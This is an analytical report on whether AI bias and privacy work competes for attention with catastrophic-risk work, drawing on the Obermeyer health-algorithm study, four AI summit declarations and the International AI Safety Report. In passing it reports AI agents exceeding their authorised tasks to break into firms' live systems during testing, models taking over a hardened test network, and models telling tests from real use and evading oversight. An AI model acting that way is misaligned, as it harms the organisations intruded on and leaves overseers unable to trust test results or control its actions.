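# AI bias, privacy and catastrophic risk: do the two agendas compete for attention?

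## Everyday harms, catastrophic risks and what it means to compete for attention

People who study or regulate the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) work on two broad agendas. One covers the everyday harms that AI systems in ordinary use cause now, chiefly unfair treatment, bias and loss of privacy. The other covers catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale because people misuse it for weapons and cyberattacks or lose control of it. The extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

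Each agenda has its own research field. AI ethics studies harms of AI to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and decisions nobody is accountable for. AI safety studies how to align highly capable AI with what people intend, how to understand its inner workings and how to secure it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. Terms such as injustice and facial recognition appeared almost only in ethics papers. Catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks, in which someone hides a trigger inside a model, appeared in safety papers. Researchers in both fields write about opaque systems and weak governance.

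Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the tension between the fields as a struggle over scarce resources, including attention, public awareness and funding. Its best-known expression is the distraction claim, that attention to catastrophic risk reduces attention to everyday harms. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found critics already making this claim, and in 2023 people began to quarrel over it publicly. Whether it is true is a factual question about newspapers, parliaments, budgets and laboratories. Answering it requires being clear about what each agenda contains and what would count as one taking attention from the other.

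### Everyday harms

A well-documented case of bias comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so a commercial algorithm scores patients to identify who should get a place. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access that outside researchers rarely get. They could examine one such algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, together with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

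A score above the 97th percentile marked a patient for automatic enrolment. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same help. To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an algorithm without this gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of those above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could enrol them on their own judgement, but this corrected little of the disparity. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that drew patients at random from the same score bands.

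The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it was biased because it predicted the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. American health care spends $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so even an accurate forecast of cost would understate Black patients' need relative to that of White patients.

The case also shows why fairness is hard to define. The algorithm was close to even-handed when judged by cost, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, but it was badly biased when judged by health. Researchers have several formal definitions of fairness, and an algorithm cannot always satisfy all of them at once, so someone has to choose. In this case, the choice was part of a seemingly technical decision about what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained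 new versions, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. *Race and Algorithms*, a Public Health Post summary of the study, reports that changing the target reduced bias by 84%.

An AI system can compromise privacy either by inferring facts that nobody disclosed or by exposing records that their owners thought were private. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites research in which language models inferred private attributes from ordinary text. The paper adds that details a user shares for separate tasks can reveal more in combination than any of them does alone.

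On 15 October 2026, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, disclosed a recent case of exposure. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records while AI companies were testing the agents. None of the organisations noticed, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). The AI companies reported the breaches to CERT-In, which did not name the companies or the victims. The records included business records, and it is unclear how many private individuals the breaches affected. The harm also arose during testing rather than ordinary use. Privacy lawyers and AI safety researchers could both consider the case part of their field.

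### Catastrophic risk

The catastrophic risk agenda is mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People who work on these risks usually divide them into weapons uplift (AI helping people make weapons), cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

Weapons uplift is the extra ability that AI gives someone trying to build a weapon of mass destruction, especially a biological or chemical one. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, AI could enable non-experts to make existing weapons and help experts to make more novel agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that general-purpose systems can already supply details about pathogens and expert-level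 laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. It is hard to judge how much material obstacles, such as getting ingredients and equipment, still hold novices back.

Evidence on cyberattacks is more direct. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in a competition, and that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. Capabilities have since improved. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test on a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack, with no way in deliberately left open. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median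 run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The test has limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Taking over one small network is also far from a catastrophe. The fear is that the same skill could be used against hospitals, power grids and other systems that many people depend on.

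Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. The breaches in India, which came after that judgement, do not meet their definition of loss of control because the AI companies discovered and reported what their agents had done, but the agents did go beyond their authorised tasks.

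### Why the divide is not simply present against future

People often call everyday harms "near-term" and catastrophic risk "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone argued in 2020 that these labels conflate four separate questions: whether research should focus on today's systems or far more advanced ones, on immediate or distant effects, on well-understood or speculative problems, and on harms of every size or mainly the largest. Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the others. For instance, a biased scoring system is existing technology, but the inequality it entrenches could outlast it by decades.

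In 2026, people concerned about catastrophic risk could also point to real incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a notice about a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which had occurred during an evaluation of OpenAI's own models. CERT-In's disclosure followed in October. These incidents were small compared with the scenarios that worry AI safety researchers, but in both, an agent exceeds its instructions and gets into other people's systems.

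Everyday harms can accumulate. Li and colleagues describe biased recommendations that recur across many decisions, and personal profiles that grow with every conversation. They give three reasons why people overlook such harms: there is no dramatic event to report; causes are hard to separate because institutions and users bring their own habits and problems; and researchers must first decide which outcome to measure, for whom and over how long. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) extends the idea of accumulation to a catastrophe that doesn't require a single superintelligent system. Under its hypothesis, many AI-driven disruptions compound and weaken society's resilience until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

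Li and colleagues suspect that vivid catastrophes attract attention that slow harms cannot. That would make it plausible that catastrophic risks distract from everyday harms. However, their paper is a position paper, and they did not measure attention.

Because the agendas overlap, any measure of whether they compete for attention depends on how news stories are classified. A story about the Indian breaches, for example, concerns both privacy and control. Counting it only under catastrophic risk would make everyday harms appear to lose attention, while counting it under both would avoid this.

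### What "attention" can mean

Several different things go by the name of attention, and the limits on them differ.

| Kind of attention | What one could count | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Survey answers on how worried people are | Rather little: a person can worry about bias and about bioweapons |
| News space | Stories, pages, minutes of broadcast | Reporters' hours and front pages, though coverage of AI as a whole can grow |
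| Lawmakers' time | Hearings, debates, clauses in bills | The parliamentary calendar, though one bill can cover both agendas |
| Money | Grants, donations, public budgets | Nobody can spend the same sum twice, though new donors can enlarge the total |
| Researchers' work | Papers, posts, doctoral places | Working hours, though newcomers can enlarge a field |
| Companies' tests | Evaluations before a release, limits on a model's use | Staff, computing power and the release date |

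Competition for one kind of attention does not prove competition for another. If newspapers dropped stories about hiring algorithms to make room for stories about rogue agents, officials drafting rules on hiring algorithms might carry on as before, because they work to a legislative timetable. A large foundation could also move its whole AI budget to catastrophic risk without any newspaper reader noticing. These kinds of attention do influence each other, since lawmakers read the news and researchers follow grants, but each such link needs its own evidence.

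The word "compete" also fits some rows better than others. When a research budget is fixed, money spent on one agenda can't be spent on the other. Public concern has no fixed total, and hearing about one danger of AI might make people more alert to the others as easily as less.

### Displacement, falling share and the test

Displacement and a falling share look alike on a chart but are different. Displacement means that more attention to one agenda leaves the other with less than it would otherwise have had. A falling share means that one agenda gets a smaller part of the total, whether or not it gets less attention in absolute terms.

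Everyday harms can receive a smaller share of coverage without receiving fewer stories. In an invented example, newspapers run 100 stories on everyday harms and 20 on catastrophe in one year, then 100 and 200 respectively some years later. The share on everyday harms falls from 83% to 33%, but the number of stories on them stays the same. On these numbers alone, it would be wrong to say that coverage of catastrophe had reduced the number of stories on bias.

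The complaint may still be right. Perhaps interest in biased algorithms was growing, and editors would have run 150 stories on everyday harms if the wave of catastrophe stories hadn't displaced 50 of them. Or perhaps interest was fading and editors would have run only 80, but excitement about catastrophe drew reporters to AI who then wrote about bias too, adding 20. Both cases produce the same 100 stories and the same 33% as a case in which the wave had no effect.

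A rising share of coverage for everyday harms does not rule out displacement either. If stories on everyday harms went from 100 to 300 while those on catastrophe went from 20 to 40, the share on everyday harms would rise from 83% to 88%. Coverage of catastrophe would still have displaced 10 stories on everyday harms if editors would otherwise have run 310.

Showing displacement requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which researchers call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, but some methods approximate it better than others, and randomised experiments do so best. Researchers assign some people by chance to read about AI catastrophe and others to read something unrelated, then ask everyone how much they worry about bias. Because chance alone formed the groups, the second group's answers show roughly what the first would have said without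 reading about catastrophe. However, a change in people's answers ten minutes later may not last, and these experiments don't measure effects on budgets or laws.

Researchers cannot run randomised experiments on a parliament or a national press. They can instead project the earlier trend in stories about everyday harms and check whether the actual count falls below it, or compare countries where catastrophe stories surged at different times. Both methods assume that nothing else important changed, but in AI something else usually has. The launch of a popular chatbot can increase both kinds of story in the same month, hiding any displacement of one by the other. An election can crowd out stories about hiring algorithms just as a laboratory's warning makes headlines, which would look like displacement even if the warning had no effect. Li and colleagues likewise caution that when people grow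 isolated while using an AI assistant, the timing alone does not establish the cause.

Records of a particular decision can sometimes show that one agenda took attention from the other. Minutes might record that a committee cancelled a hearing on facial recognition to make room for one on bioweapons, or a funder might write to a grantee that its money is going to catastrophic risk instead. Such documents are good evidence of a single swap, but they don't establish whether another committee or funder took up what the first one dropped.

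## What the AI summit declarations say about bias, privacy and catastrophe

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. At each summit, many countries negotiated a short, non-binding declaration. The Bletchley declaration covers both biased systems and catastrophe, while the New Delhi declaration covers neither.

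A declaration is fair evidence of what governments were willing to call a priority together, since any of them could object to the wording or refuse to sign. It is poor evidence of what they did afterwards, because it allots no money and no court or inspector enforces it. A government can sign a paragraph on privacy and do nothing, or sign a text that never mentions privacy and pass a strict privacy law the same year. The verbs suggest how far the signatories meant to go. To "note" or "welcome" something commits them to nothing, while to "resolve" or "plan" to do it gives critics something to check later.

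### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK convened the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. New Zealand joined almost a year later.

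The governments addressed everyday harms first, observing that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it poses significant risks there. They listed what "needs to be addressed", including human rights, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection. They called these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency" of addressing them. But the only action they took in that paragraph was to welcome other people's efforts in "existing fora and other relevant initiatives", which they did not name.

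The Bletchley Declaration then turns to frontier AI. It warns that deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and it is especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". It describes addressing bias and privacy as urgent, and deepening the understanding of frontier risks as "especially urgent".

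The promises follow the same ranking. The signatories resolved to work together on the broad range of AI risks through existing forums, but to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. Their agenda for frontier risks was to build a shared scientific understanding of them and to develop risk-based policies in each country, including tests for models and more openness from the companies that build them. The International AI Safety Report, which the summit commissioned, later took up the scientific task. The governments also backed an international research network on frontier AI safety and said they looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but they planned no report, network or meeting on bias or privacy.

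A reasonable defence of this division is that international bodies were already working on fairness and data protection. When leaders met in Seoul six months later, they listed the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the Council of Europe and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) as places where AI governance was under way. Frontier risk had no comparable forum, so a summit convened to provide one would naturally focus on that risk. This arrangement would hurt work on everyday harms only if the summits drew away officials, money or political interest that the older bodies needed. The declaration does not show whether they did.

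Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the AI: Futures and Responsibility programme at the University of Cambridge, responded on the first day of the summit in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). He welcomed the consensus on frontier risks and was pleased that the signatories had also listed fairness, bias and privacy. Those problems arise across a huge range of systems already in use, he wrote, many of which affect vulnerable communities, and a focus on the frontier "must not detract" from dealing with them. The comment appeared on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so at least some people who take catastrophic risk seriously shared the worry about distraction. He was also dissatisfied with the safety policies that six leading companies had released the week before, which he said lacked key detail. Civil-society groups protested at the summit's guest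 list.

### Seoul, May 2024

On the first day of the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), published by the UK government. At Bletchley, the same eleven had joined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies in a separate statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). On the second day in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China, which had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, is not listed as a party to either Seoul text.

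The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. They called for cooperation to protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and privacy, and advocated policies that promote gender and linguistic diversity. They did not mention bias, fairness or discrimination, and they did not describe any catastrophe. They contributed to the catastrophic risk agenda by supporting the creation and expansion of AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that research and test AI models, and by promising to promote cooperation among them.

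The ministers were more specific. They called it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", from current systems as well as frontier ones. Their statement lists privacy, accountability and data protection as principles of "AI safety and security", using "AI safety" more broadly than the research field does. On these matters, the ministers only encouraged everyone involved to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts. They also wrote that vulnerable groups should share in AI's benefits. Like the leaders, they did not mention bias or fairness.

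On catastrophic risk, the ministers described two cases that the Bletchley signatories had only alluded to. In one, a model gives meaningful help to non-state actors who want to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. In the other, a model evades human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or replicating itself without permission. The ministers did not include cyberattacks, which had worried the governments at Bletchley, among the severe risks.

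The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the levels at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. None of the four summits produced a promise that is easier to check. The hosts also publicised this one. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government's account, opens with the thresholds and reports nothing comparable on privacy.

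Sixteen companies, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks, at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep its models below that point, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*. Such a document is now usually called a frontier safety framework. A company could publish one without finding out whether its model treats job applicants equally. More organisations had signed the commitments by February 2025, according to an update to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

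The United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, by contrast, complained to the summit that companies and governments were still deploying AI with little oversight or accountability, China Daily reported. He called for global governance that put human rights and human dignity first, according to the same report.

### Paris, February 2025

*France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the French government shifted the focus from safety to "action", which largely meant getting people to use AI and invest in it. France invited more than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries, whereas the UK had capped its summit at 100 people from 30 countries. France also announced investment commitments of over €109 billion.

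Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the main statement, according to the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) also lists signatories outside government, including the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Hugging Face.

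The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They called for "a global reflection" that would cover safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. They did not mention bias, discrimination, privacy, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not mention the thresholds, for which ministers had hoped to have proposals by then. The practical steps were a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs.

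The summit also addressed both agendas outside this statement. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described a separate "Trust in AI" track that dealt with the safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' Seoul commitments. The international network of safety institutes held its second meeting during the summit. On everyday harms, *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* describes a separate statement on AI and work that encouraged safeguards against bias in hiring and management systems. So the organisers had moved both agendas away from the text that most governments signed and most newspapers reported.

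The United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the main statement. Baroness Twycross, a UK minister, explained the British decision in a letter to another member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions AI raises for national security. The UK did sign summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

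The US government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS cites reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. So the British wanted more on a subject close to catastrophic risk, while the Americans apparently wanted less on equality. Neither government is on record as objecting that one agenda had crowded out the other. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, responded with *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

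People who worry about catastrophic risk were the loudest critics. Transformer's *Leaked* had published a draft a few days before the summit, and the adopted text is almost identical, so criticisms of the draft also apply to the final version. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's safety institute, found little in it except platitudes. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns on AI safety, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns on risks from advanced AI, asked countries not to sign the declaration, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. The summit's chief, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

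Critics of the Paris text on the safety side wanted more action on present-day harms as well as catastrophe, and did not describe the organisers as dropping catastrophe to make room for them. Transformer complained that the draft also failed to tackle present-day harms, since on energy and work it offered only observatories to study them. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance group The Future Society, praised the energy observatory and the public-interest platform, and asked for stronger efforts against both systemic risks and "group-based harms".

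CSIS similarly observed that the host, President Emmanuel Macron, did not mention fundamental rights or trustworthiness when he described a European model for AI. Both had been central to the EU's approach since 2020. He spoke instead of protecting intellectual property, creativity and children.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The fourth summit was the first in a developing country. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsing its declaration. Counts differ because countries kept joining. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), a copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, without Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The United States signed this time, as did the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran.

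The ministry's copy does not contain the words risk, harm, safety, rights, privacy, bias, discrimination, fairness, transparency, accountability or catastrophe in any form. It also does not mention weapons, surveillance or human oversight. The governments wrote about affordable access to AI, economic growth, scientific research, skills, energy efficiency and security. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The governments usually "recognize" or "take note of" things, mostly voluntary platforms, playbooks and guiding principles.

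The passage under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to addressing either agenda, though it spells out neither. The signatories recognised the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. Read generously, "security" could cover both agendas, since a secure system leaks fewer personal records and is harder for an attacker to turn into a weapon.

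The phrase "deepening our understanding" in this passage also appears in the declaration from the first summit, at Bletchley. The signatories there affirmed that deepening their understanding of frontier risks and of actions to address them was "especially urgent". At New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" "remains important". The New Delhi passage thus refers to aspects rather than risks and doesn't call the work urgent. However, the shared phrase is common in diplomacy, and nothing shows that anyone edited the one text into the other.

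On 10 February, six days before the summit opened, the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft as *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft has the same wording on security as the final text and also omits both kinds of harm, so the omissions were not a last-minute concession to win over Washington. Whether earlier drafts included more is unknown.

Some press reports credited the declaration with content that it lacks. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, described a cautious tone on risks from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, none of which the declaration mentions. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, listed ethical safeguards and transparency among the declaration's ambitions. Speakers at the summit did raise such subjects. In his opening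 remarks, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called for collective solutions to mitigate risks (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, 2026). This matters for measuring attention by counting news stories, because a story that links a declaration to a risk is not proof that governments agreed anything about that risk.

The companies' promises had also changed. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, according to Telecom Live's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They committed to analyse how people use AI and to publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also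 committed to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. In *The Big Picture*, The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an existing voluntary scheme.

Neither commitment limits what a company may release. TIME noted that they do not overtly mention the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate action on AI risks. The language tests are relevant to everyday harms, because a health chatbot that gives worse answers in Tamil than in English disadvantages Tamil speakers. But the Indian government presented the tests as a way to improve performance and widen access, and did not mention discrimination.

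Human rights groups were as disappointed as safety campaigners had been in Paris. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty International found no concrete commitment to halt what it called destructive practices, and pointed to predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, expected "little more than spectacle". Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, told AFP that the declaration was another round of generic voluntary promises. She took the American signature as a sign that the AI industry approved of it.

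From the other side, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that many risks discussed in the corridors with greater urgency than ever "didn't make it to the official outcome". His examples were child safety, national security and loss of control, which include a present harm as well as catastrophic ones. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, was milder, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding ones on them.

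The signatories disagreed about what they had endorsed. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. In the same week, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as a way of strengthening global AI governance. The declaration is compatible with both positions, so it does not constrain the United States or the EU on this question.

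### Did one agenda gain what the other lost?

| Text | Signatories | Everyday harms named | Catastrophic risks named | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Bias, fairness, privacy, human rights | Misuse and loss of control, with concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Everyday harms: cooperation through existing forums. Frontier risks: shared research, national policies |
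| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Privacy, human rights | None in particular | Cooperation among safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Privacy, data protection, human rights | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade oversight | Proposals on thresholds for severe risks before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Human rights, gender equality, consumer protection | None | Public-interest AI platform, observatories on energy and jobs, work on information integrity |
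| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and one UN fund | None | None | Voluntary platforms and guidance on access, skills, science, energy and security |

The declarations only partly fit the idea that one agenda gains attention when the other loses it. Between Bletchley and Seoul, the governments dropped bias and fairness and described weapons and runaway models in more detail, which looks like a trade. Between Seoul and Paris, they shifted slightly the other way, dropping catastrophe and adding gender equality and consumer protection, though they also dropped privacy. At New Delhi, they dropped what was left of both agendas.

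Over the whole period, the declarations went from naming both agendas as concerns to mentioning neither, while coverage of access, investment, skills and energy grew. CSIS had already noted that, in Paris, Macron and the Trump administration both played down "rights and risks" in favour of opportunity. One contribution to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, traces a shift from existential risk at Bletchley to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. That account is true of the discussion around the summits, but it leaves out the similar decline in attention to bias and privacy.

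Four summits also cannot show that the two agendas gain and lose attention together, because too much else changed between them. Each host chose the theme, and the UK and the United States both had new governments by the time of the Paris summit. The list of signatories also grew, and a text that the United States, China, Russia and Iran can all sign is likely to have little substance on almost any contested subject. AFP reported that India's government delayed the release of the New Delhi text by a day to collect more signatures. The number of signatories is not a full explanation, since the United States and China had both agreed to a text on bias and catastrophe at Bletchley. The UK, which had found too little about national security in the Paris statement, signed a text in New Delhi that does not mention it. Politics at the time of each summit seems to have mattered more than any fixed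 view of either agenda.

Catastrophic risk and its thresholds dropped out of the summit's main text within nine months, even though catastrophic risk had received stronger verbs than bias, a programme of work and a deadline. Yet CSIS found that many of the companies that had signed at Seoul had complied with their commitments by the Paris summit, although none of them presented its framework there. Since work on a risk can continue after the declarations drop it, the disappearance of bias from the same texts is weak evidence that governments had stopped working on bias.

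The only remaining support for the distraction claim in the summit record is the division of labour at Bletchley, which can be interpreted in two ways. In one interpretation, governments used their first big meeting on AI to build a programme for frontier risks and left everyday harms to others, so when interest in frontier risks faded, there was no second programme to replace it. In the other, alarm about frontier AI was the reason for the meeting, and without it 28 countries would not have met in November 2023 and written that bias and privacy were critically important. Both interpretations fit all the declarations equally well, because they differ over what governments would have done if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

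## How treaties, UN texts and the International AI Safety Report divide the risks

At Bletchley, governments left bias and privacy to existing forums and started their own programme for frontier risks. Whether this left any risks unaddressed depends on what other international bodies did. By summer 2026, they had produced a human rights treaty on AI, a code of conduct for companies, several UN resolutions and two scientific assessments. One of the assessments, the International AI Safety Report, lost its sections on bias and privacy in 2026.

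### Why the safety report no longer covers bias and privacy

The safety report summarises research on general-purpose AI and makes no policy recommendations. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), lists biased outputs, scams and deepfakes among the harms AI was already causing. It includes mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control among the worst possible outcomes.

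The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) sorts 13 risks into three groups according to how the harm comes about. People can misuse AI, AI can malfunction, and harm can arise because so much of society uses it. The report calls the last group systemic risks, whereas the EU AI Act uses that term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The report lists bias under malfunctions, between unreliable answers and loss of control, and privacy under systemic risks, between environmental damage and copyright infringement.

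A year later, Bengio and colleagues kept the three groups but covered only eight risks.

| Group | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; **bias**; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
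| Systemic risks | Labour market; global research divide; market concentration; environment; **privacy**; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues confirm in a footnote that the new edition of the International AI Safety Report is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also addressed topics such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition focuses on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that a summary of the evidence is most useful there because scientific understanding is thinnest. They also wanted to complement the work of a new UN scientific panel, which would consider broader concerns. They don't claim that the risks the new edition covers are worse than bias, and they caution that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action".

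The focus on emerging risks only partly explains the cuts. In 2025, Bengio listed several harms as already well established: scams, sexual imagery made without consent or depicting children, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The 2026 edition still covers scams, sexual imagery and unreliability, but not bias or privacy. Yet the evidence on privacy was thin, since researchers had not found widespread privacy violations associated with general-purpose AI. Knowledge of bias was also still changing, and the 2025 edition describes new evidence of subtler forms. The wish to leave both subjects to the UN panel explains their removal better than the state of the science.

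The 2026 edition covers more than catastrophic risk. It cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Bengio and colleagues report that such imagery overwhelmingly targets women and girls, so the report still covers unequal harm even though it no longer has a section on bias.

In 2025, bias had eight pages, privacy had five, and three catastrophic risks (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control) had 26 in total. In 2026, those three risks had 22 pages, so they did not take over the pages that bias and privacy lost. Their share of the pages on individual risks still rose from 30% to 43%, because the total fell from 87 to 51. These counts are only a rough guide, since the two editions have different layouts.

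The decision is better evidence for the distraction claim than the page counts, because a prominent scientific body stopped covering bias and privacy to concentrate on the frontier of AI, and said so. Whether bias and privacy lost attention overall depends on what the UN panel did with them.

### What the UN panel took up

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a forum for governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It adopted the resolution that created them, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Each year the panel must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel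 and Global Dialogue*.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, also co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other panel members contributed to the report. However, the new edition of the report came out in February 2026, five months before the panel published anything.

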